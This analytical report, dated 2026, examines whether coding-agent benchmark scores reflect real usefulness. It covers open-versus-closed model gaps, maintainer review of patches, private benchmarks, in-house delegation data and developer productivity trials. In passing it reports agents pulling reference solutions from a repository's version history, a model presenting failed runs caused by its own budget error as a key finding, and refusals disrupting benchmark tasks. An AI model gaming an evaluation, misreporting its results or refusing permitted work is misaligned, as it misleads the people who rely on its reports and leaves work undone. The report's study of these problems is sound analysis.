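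Some later estimates cover narrower abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of six to seven months in cybersecurity, from October 2026, and about seven months on a test using photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

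| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best available each day | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

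The dispute over GLM-5.2 is fairly small. CAISI's estimate of six months falls within Brand's preferred range of three to seven, and SemiAnalysis also found GLM-5.2 to be at about the level of GPT-5.2. A buyer cannot tell from these figures how well a model will do on a particular kind of work. Lambert (2026) similarly complains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure for the gap hides which abilities open models have matched.

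### Kimi K3 on Moonshot's tests and on other people's

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* card compares the model with closed rivals on nine coding benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine, GPT-5.6 Sol on seven and Claude Fable 5 on three. Even on Moonshot's private test, Kimi Code Bench, Fable 5 scored 76.9 to Kimi K3's 72.9, although refusals or fallbacks affected 14 of Fable's 80 tasks.

Kimi K3's score on the official DeepSWE leaderboard is almost identical to the score Moonshot reported. Kimi K3 also reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, as Coutures, Drew and Holmes report in *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*.

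Kimi K3 also did well on some private tests. It ranked third on Vals AI's index, behind Fable 5 at 75.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 74.8 per cent. Gradient argues that a fair comparison needs private tests and the same harness for every model, and names Vals AI as one of two evaluators that meet this standard.

Kimi K3 was much further behind in cybersecurity. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asked them to turn each one into the most powerful attack they could. The strongest closed models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

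The testers also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

Moonshot's card has no comparable test of building attacks, so these results don't contradict it. But they show that a reader could be far off in assuming that a model that matches the leaders at writing software also matches them at attacking it.

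Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis accept that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their combined agent tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute part of this mismatch to Anthropic's products and much of the rest to problems with the benchmarks, especially the public ones. Their preference is weak evidence because it comes from one firm, whose staff knew which model they were using.

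### Databricks' private codebase

The data company Databricks tested coding agents on its own software, which has several million lines in more than ten languages. The tasks in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, come from recent changes that the company's engineers wrote by hand. The team rewrote each description to give the goal without the solution, and kept the tests hidden. People checked every task and rewrote some tests that had rejected valid alternative solutions.

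Some early scores looked suspiciously high. The team read the trajectories and found that agents could recover the engineers' solution from the project's version history, so it cut the working copy off from the repository during each run.

Vaughan (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 tied statistically on a private test, both scoring about 87.5 per cent. GLM-5.2 cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus 4.8. The top group scored between 82 and 90 per cent and also included some configurations of GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 therefore did better against Opus 4.8 on this test than on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI found it 12 points behind.

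The tie could hide a real gap between the models. Gaba and colleagues don't say how many tasks they used, and with 100 tasks, a score of 87 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6.6 points. They also chose changes confined to a few modules. About a quarter of the work their engineers normally give to coding agents was simple, and 60 per cent was of medium difficulty. If the benchmark has a similar mix, most of its tasks may be too easy to separate the strongest models. The team plans to add harder ones.

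Databricks hosts GLM and sells software for switching between models, so it benefits if customers believe several models are good enough. But it also acted on the result, according to The Decoder, by planning for its own developers to rely on GLM-5.2 for daily work.

### Ten tasks from other companies

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code that the vendor licensed from several businesses. In one task, an agent has to repair a billing service that sends every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent has to find many of the details in the code and the connected services.

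Each model ran in a command-line coding product, usually its maker's own, and attempted all ten tasks eight times.

| Model | Harness | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Claude Code | 28.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Kimi Code | 18.8 |
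| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2 |

The two open models rank among the closed ones. But ten tasks are very few, even with eight attempts at each. A score of 30 per cent has a margin of error of 10 points if the tasks are equally hard for the model, and 28 points if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The order could easily change with ten different tasks, so this table is not enough to conclude that GLM-5.3 is better than Kimi K3, or that either is better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

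### Why a model's standing changes

Selective reporting explains some of the difference between launch announcements and outside tests. Apidog's *GLM-5.2 Benchmarks and Specs* repeats Zhipu's figures for SWE-bench Pro, on which GLM-5.2 leads GPT-5.5 by 62.1 to 58.6. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 21 points on DeepSWE, so a company that wants to look strong will give SWE-bench Pro more prominence. But Zhipu published the weaker results too. According to Moonshot's footnotes, GLM-5.2's low scores on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon both come from Zhipu's launch post. Selective reporting also can't explain the gap between Verified and PortBench, because CAISI ran and published both.

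Training towards public tests is a better candidate. It would raise a model's Verified score more than its PortBench score, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do more of it. If they do, an open model should score lower on PortBench than a closed model with the same Verified score. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scores slightly higher on PortBench than GPT-5.4 mini, and their Verified scores are almost the same. One pair of models can't settle the question, particularly since OpenAI may also train its small models towards public tests. The Databricks result also counts against this being the main explanation, because GLM-5.2 tied with Opus 4.8 on private tasks it couldn't have trained on.

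Porting a program may strain a simple harness more than fixing a bug does, since ports probably take longer runs and use more of the token budget. If so, a mismatch between model and harness could lower GLM-5.2's PortBench score. The available comparisons suggest that the choice of harness has only a small effect on the strongest models' performance. Databricks ran the same models in their makers' harnesses and in a simpler one, Pi, and found no difference in quality, although costs sometimes more than doubled. On Moonshot's private test, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 in its own harness and 73.7 in Claude Code. Neither comparison involved porting.

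The remaining explanation is that the models are good at different things. GLM-5.2 keeps up with the leading closed models on fairly contained changes, such as those at Databricks, but falls behind when it has to build something larger, as in DeepSWE and PortBench. This fits most of the results and would also explain why GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, has the same weakness as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The SWE-Marathon results fit less well because GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did equally badly, but its 20 tasks are too few to be strong evidence. A real difference in ability on larger jobs is probably the main cause of the PortBench gap, and training towards public tests probably adds to it.

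CAISI could fairly easily test whether the harness or the token budget explains GLM-5.2's score of 42 per cent on PortBench. It already has the model on its own servers, and could rerun the benchmark in Claude Code or Zhipu's ZCode with a larger token budget. If the score rose to near GPT-5.5's 78 per cent, the original harness or budget would explain the gap. Only CAISI can run this experiment, because nobody else has the tasks.

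## Would the people who maintain the software accept the code?

Most of the results so far are based on hidden tests, for both public and private code. In a working project, a maintainer usually decides whether to accept a change, and can reject one that passes every test.

### What a maintainer looks for

Suppose the agent's calendar fix works, and events on the 31st now show up in every month. The maintainer still has plenty to check.

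- Scope: the agent may have reformatted the whole file, so that the six lines that matter are hidden among three hundred.
- Readability: another programmer has to be able to see why the code does what it does.
- Conventions: the library may already have a function that finds the last day of a month, in which case the agent shouldn't have written its own.
- Side effects: a payroll program that uses the library may have worked around the bug by adding the missing event itself, and would now have two.
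- Documentation: users need to know that an event on the 31st moves to the 30th in short months.
- Upkeep: every special case in the code is something that a later contributor has to understand before changing anything nearby.

Scope is the easiest of these to measure. Shayanfar and colleagues compared patches from Claude and Qwen agents with the human fixes. The larger Claude models tended to match the human fixes in scope, while Qwen's passing patches often went beyond them. A bigger patch can be good, but it takes longer to review.

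### METR's review of passing patches

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The 296 patches came from five closed models, and 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

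METR was lenient in some ways. It deleted leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. It also didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from people.

As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent scores 50.

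After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR's margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68 per cent, which is based on only 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be between about 16 and 30 points, so there is a real gap, but this is only a rough estimate of its size.

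The gap doesn't seem to come from maintainers being picky about finishing touches. METR also tried an easier standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainers judged it at least 80 per cent of the way to acceptable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met that standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and the benchmark's tests had missed these failures. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude 4 Opus differed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly in that patches that had failed the tests now passed them but fell short on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality.

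METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to review. Human contributors normally get comments and revise their code, and an agent might fix many of these faults if someone pointed them out or gave it better instructions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable code.

The review was also artificial in ways that could affect the result. The issues were old, the project's usual automatic checks weren't available, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch from the project's history. Recognising the patch would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the agents look worse. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could be due to either the reviewer or the project. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

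### Real pull requests

AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan published in 2025, collects more than 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to public projects. Maintainers accepted the agents' pull requests less often than people's, even though the agents' changes tended to be simpler.

These are real decisions, which METR's were not, but an acceptance rate from such records depends on a lot besides the quality of the code, including the mix of tasks. Suppose maintainers accept 90 per cent of documentation fixes and 50 per cent of new features, whoever writes them. An agent that people use for documentation four times out of five will have an acceptance rate of 82 per cent, while an equally skilled agent that they use for features four times out of five will have a rate of 58 per cent. Shayanfar and colleagues cite reports from companies that acceptance varied with the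 kind of work.

The choice of project also affects the acceptance rate. People are more likely to send an agent's work to a project that welcomes it, and they may throw away the worst attempts before anyone else sees them. Someone who runs an agent on their own repository can merge the result without reading it, and it will still be recorded as an accepted pull request. The acceptance rate can also understate quality, since a maintainer may close a good pull request because somebody else fixed the bug first.

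AIDev sorts pull requests by product, such as Codex or Cursor. Some of these products can run several models, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about any particular open model.

### FrontierCode

A benchmark can avoid these selection effects by giving every model the same tasks and writing down in advance what a maintainer would demand. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released such a benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent also gets the project's rules on testing and style.

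No maintainer reads the agents' patches. The task authors turned their standards into checks, some of which are unusual:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch patches that stray too far.
- A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so a good solution doesn't fail over a function name.
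- Another model judges style and design from written criteria.

Each check is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and every other patch gets a weighted score.

One task is to write a C++ function that the whole project will use to print warnings. Claude Opus 4.8's code used the new function for only the first line of multi-line warnings and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text. But if the maintainers later send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there, and the task's author made this a blocker.

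Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the test harder in October. Its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines than those in version 1.1, and it has 43 per cent more blockers. Many of them check thoroughness, for example whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in neighbouring code. The table shows scores out of 100, each at the model's best reasoning setting.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop (points) |
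|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The two open models come last on version 2.0, more than 20 points behind the leaders. They come much closer on other benchmarks. In Liu and Han's runs on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was roughly 10 points behind Opus 5.5. On a leaderboard on the website of the programming language Kotlin, Opus 5.5 resolved 75.3 per cent of tasks, DeepSeek 67.7 and Kimi K3 66.7. On a leaderboard from Ruby on Rails (2026), a web framework, Kimi K3 scored 90 per cent in September and the leaders 92.

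Open models probably did worse on version 2.0 more because of its larger changes and stricter demands than because of the switch from tests to maintainers' criteria. Version 1.1 also had maintainers' criteria, and the open models were only about 10 points behind, which is evidence against the idea that they write working code that nobody would merge. If the scores are treated as pass rates, Opus 5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times Kimi K3's on both version 1.1 and the Kotlin tasks, but nearly four times as high on version 2.0. Open models had already fallen behind on larger jobs in DeepSWE and PortBench, which use tests alone.

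Scores also vary among the closed models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 7 points ahead of DeepSeek and 19 behind Opus 5.5. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that in Artificial Analysis' own runs, Gemini scored 25.7 per cent, slightly behind DeepSeek's 28. DeepSeek's score there is almost 9 points higher than in Cognition's table. Artificial Analysis tested a release labelled 1017, and a newer version or a different setup could explain the difference.

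Artificial Analysis (2026) added FrontierCode 2.0 to its general index in October, and the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. But FrontierCode makes up only 15 per cent of the index, and several other tests changed at the same time.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. A benchmark on which every model does badly supports its argument that coding agents need more than a strong model, and the benchmark also ranks its own model, SWE-2, though SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth in the new version. A more practical problem is that the tasks are private, so outsiders can't check Cognition's claim that FrontierCode makes 81 per cent fewer grading errors. In its announcement, Cognition applies that figure to wrongly accepted patches in one place and to all errors in another.

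### Staff engineers' tasks

FrontierCode still grades only the patch. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the training-data company Surge AI, the right response may be a warning or a question instead of code. Senior engineers wrote its 60 tasks, most of which are set in private business code. The name refers to the "L7" grade of staff engineer, someone who gets vague requests such as "make this faster" and has to work out what could go wrong.

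In one task, a user wants a typo fixed in a configuration file for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers. The fix takes one line, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, which distributes traffic among the servers. A good agent fixes the typo and warns the user about the load balancer before anyone deploys the change.

Another user asked for a way to split a donation between several charities. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, with a new interface and new database structure, and 267 tests passed. The app already had this feature, and Opus had come across the code for it. A maintainer would now have two versions to look after.

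The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, reads the agent's messages and commands, runs its code and checks the attempt against a list of criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets all the important ones, about six per task. More than half of these concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent questioned a false premise or honestly reported what it checked.

Each of 19 models made three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 31.1. The open Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 16.7 per cent, Kimi K3 12.2 and GLM-5.3 9.4. Again, several closed models from other companies did no better than the best of these, including Gemini 4 Argon at 16.1 and Grok 4.7 at 12.2. The wide gap separates Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else. Differences within the lower group could be due to chance.

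It is less clear how far to trust the grader, GPT-6 Sol. In a comparison on five tasks, three other models agreed with an engineer on 85 to 86 per cent of criteria, about as often as a second engineer did. When the three models were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. Even 85 per cent is modest when one missed criterion fails the attempt. If disagreements were independent, two engineers would agree on all six important criteria only 38 per cent of the time, although they could disagree on a criterion and both still grade the attempt as a fail.

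### Does acceptability rise with test scores?

Better models on tests also tend to do better with maintainers, but part of this is automatic. A patch that doesn't work is seldom acceptable, so the share of tasks that end in an acceptable patch is roughly

share that pass the tests × share of passing patches that a maintainer accepts

On METR's averages, about 58 per cent of patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 39 per cent of those, which is 23 per cent of all patches before the adjustment for human patches. If a model passed the tests 80 per cent of the time and maintainers accepted the same share of its passing patches, the overall figure would be 31 per cent. To find out whether writing acceptable code is a separate ability from passing tests, we need to know whether that share changes as models pass more tests.

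METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That would happen even if maintainers always accepted the same 39 per cent of the code that passed the tests, since acceptance would then rise by only 0.39 points for each point gained on the tests. The difference also shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when only the models that were the best of their time are included.

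Comparing individual models is more informative. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude 4 Opus on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than that of Anthropic's models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests on only three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus and improved mainly in quality. This suggests that writing acceptable code is at least partly separate from passing tests, though the difference in quality could still be a matter of habit that a few lines of instruction would change.

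There is less evidence on open models because METR tested none. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although different testers ran the two models. On sudo L7, Kimi scored 14 points lower than Astra. These results would fit Kimi being better at well-defined jobs and worse at judging vague ones, but chance could explain the Terminal-Bench lead and possibly the sudo L7 gap. The sudo L7 leaderboard gives only one pass rate per model, so readers can't tell how often Kimi's code failed to work and how often it worked but fell short in judgement. Surge AI has stored a verdict for every criterion, so it could count each kind of failure.

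## Do higher scores mean more useful work in real jobs?

Writing code that maintainers would merge is only part of a programmer's job. Epoch AI has tried to test more of what a job involves by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the work tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but Fable averaged 82 per cent on the work tasks and Astra averaged 65 per cent.

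### Epoch AI's test on its own work

People grade the models' output by hand against a rubric of what Epoch AI would require from an employee. The score is the share of items that the output meets. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models both scored 65 per cent in the previous round, in October. They treat only a score of 100 as good enough to hand a task over. A model at 65 may be less than two-thirds of the way there, because the items it missed may be the hardest ones.

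One October task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who trusted that finding would have been worse off than with no experiment. In another task, Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

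The November models had similar weaknesses. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so self-review would probably not catch these faults. The best result was on a data centre analysis task, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

The test is small, and all its tasks come from one research organisation. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round had about as many, chance could explain the 17-point gap between the two models unless the gap was fairly steady from task to task, with a standard deviation below about 25 points.

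Epoch AI also drops tasks that models have learned to do. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore leaves out some work that models already do well enough.

Two models can tie on an index and still differ a lot at work because an index averages over different abilities. Lee gives an example from an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Its lead in mathematics wouldn't help a company that wants bugs fixed. For this reason, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety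 and Usability* for publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses.

### OpenAI's 46 per cent

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents succeed at work that the company's researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without human help finished an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

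Like the acceptance rates of agents' pull requests, this average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. For a team that gave its agents only these two kinds of work, the average would be 68 per cent if four in five tasks were monitoring tasks, and 36 per cent if one in five were. Either average, or OpenAI's 46 per cent, would be a very poor guide for a team that writes only serving code.

A change in the task mix can also raise the average even if the agents do not improve. In this example, raising the share of monitoring from 20 to 39 per cent would lift the average from 36 to 46. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's task mix did change between March and October, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Tasks that take a person four to eight hours showed a similar rise, from 13 to 35 per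 cent.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably keep many of the ones they expect an agent to fail, so these aren't success rates for all their work. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, whether or not anyone would sensibly delegate them.

The definition of success matters too. In its earlier report, from September, OpenAI counted some tasks as successes even though a person had stepped in. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Most benchmarks allow no interventions, so they don't measure how much help an agent needs to finish a job.

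Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with METR's time horizons. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index instead of using direct measurements. But even if those estimates were wrong by a factor of five, the gap would still be large.

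### What a job adds to a task

Some benchmarks try to imitate paid work outside programming. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them:

- GDPval, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations. People take about seven hours on average.
- APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, at about two hours each.
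- The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, mostly visual work such as animation and product design. The freelancers reported an average of 29 hours.

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents each give the agent one fixed request and grade one set of results. A real client answers questions, changes the requirements and comments on drafts. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files the agent needs. APEX-Agents adds duplicates, half-finished documents and files from unrelated projects, but Brand and Burnham can't tell how realistic this mess is. None of the three gives the agent a company's policies, processes or strategy to consider.

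In a job, the calendar bug might first appear as a customer's complaint that a rent reminder had disappeared, rather than as a clear report about events on the 31st. A programmer would have to find out which reminder, work out the pattern and ask whether anyone had promised the customer a date for the fix. A colleague might remember the answer, or it could be in a system that the programmer isn't allowed to open. Jarmak points out that large organisations often divide their code so that no single account can reach all of it. Their full test suites can also be too slow to run after every change.

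Another difference is that real work gets interrupted. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent's duties change and it has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models stayed below 20 per cent. With 56 simulations, each leader's score has a margin of error of 12 or 13 points, so chance could explain the gap between the two leaders but not Fable's lead over the thirteen.

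A simulated day at a computer still leaves out much of most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" as good as human experts at intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that most jobs include many other tasks.

### The cost of checking

Someone has to check an agent's work before using it, and this can take longer than the agent saved. Suppose a person would need *T* hours for a task. Briefing the agent and checking its result take *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The average time with the agent is

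*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

This is less than *T* only if *c* is less than *pT*. For a three-hour task, briefing and checking must take less than 142 minutes if the agent succeeds 79 per cent of the time, 83 minutes at 46 per cent and 45 minutes at 25 per cent. An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot. The formula somewhat overstates the time needed, since a failed attempt may contain useful parts, but it also assumes the person spots every failure.

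Missed failures can create far more work than the task itself. For the agent that succeeds 79 per cent of the time, if briefing and checking take half an hour and the checker catches every failure, the average time falls from three hours to about 68 minutes. If the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure causes 100 hours of extra work, the average rises to 3 hours and 10 minutes, which is longer than doing the job by hand, even though the agent's pass rate hasn't changed.

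A pass rate also counts every failure the same. An agent that watches a training run may raise a false alarm, which takes an engineer a few minutes to check, or miss a fault, which can waste days of computing. Two agents with the same score could make these errors in very different proportions.

The time spent checking a model's work also weakens the case for choosing an open model on price alone. On Databricks' private tasks, GLM-5.2 cost 66 cents less per task than Claude Opus 4.8. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, GLM-5.2 saves money overall only if briefing it and checking and repairing its work takes less than about 24 seconds longer per task.

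Agents may also produce more work than people can check. Jarmak writes that large organisations were short of reviewers even before agents arrived. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that for more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Researchers there criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend a growing share of their time checking work as agents carry out more of it.

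### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a well-known experiment to test whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

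Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a fairly strong model by the benchmarks of the time, since it could solve about two-fifths of SWE-bench Verified on its own. But the developers already knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from an agent searching the code, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. The result applies to experts like these using early-2025 tools, which have since changed greatly. It doesn't show that AI also slowed down beginners or people working in unfamiliar code.

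METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). New recruits took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither group showed a clear time saving.

The estimates probably understate how much time AI saves, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, it saves 20 per cent of the total time. If the developer held back those four tasks, the measured saving would be zero.

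METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR concluded that developers were probably getting a bigger speed-up than a year earlier, but that its data were weak evidence of how much. It decided to redesign the experiment.

The small CORE-Bench trial of 2026 found a much clearer time saving, with people taking about twice as long without an agent. But the job was well defined, and the participants were working in code they hadn't written.

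OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. They may be right about how useful the agents are, but the first trial is a reason for caution about such opinions, because METR's developers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their own work.

### Does a higher rank predict a more useful model?

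Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a separately measured outcome. For coding models, the outcome could be how much work people finish, which model they prefer or whether they keep using it. A direct test would randomly assign several models to similar groups of workers, measure the outcome and compare the result with the benchmark ranking. It would need a fair number of models, because a random ranking of two models would match the benchmark half the time, while a random ranking of five would match it only once in 120 times.

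METR's trials compared AI with no AI, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps more than a lower-scoring one. The comparisons below involve several models, but none assigned models to workers at random.

GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's set of agent benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues write that it didn't give users a better experience. They attribute this to the harness, saying Anthropic had worked harder on Claude Code than OpenAI had on Codex. This is the firm's impression, not a measurement, and it covers only one pair of models.

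The Remote Labor Index gives stronger evidence, because human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work on 15.8 per cent of the freelance projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. The 9.5-point difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is probably real, since its margin of error is about 5.5 points. The two models were almost level on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, but that leaderboard is nearly saturated, and Terminal-Bench was never meant to predict skill at animation or product design.

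Even two tests of the same kind of work can rank models differently. Mercor added tasks to the public GDPval benchmark and published scores for both versions.

| Model | Original public benchmark (%) | Mercor's extended version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 |

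Fable 5 comes last on the public version and first on the extended one. The rank correlation between the two columns (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) is −0.2, but it rises to 0.6 without Fable 5. The other four models are within 1.5 points of one another on the public version, so small differences in score decide their order there. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that the public benchmark isn't enough.

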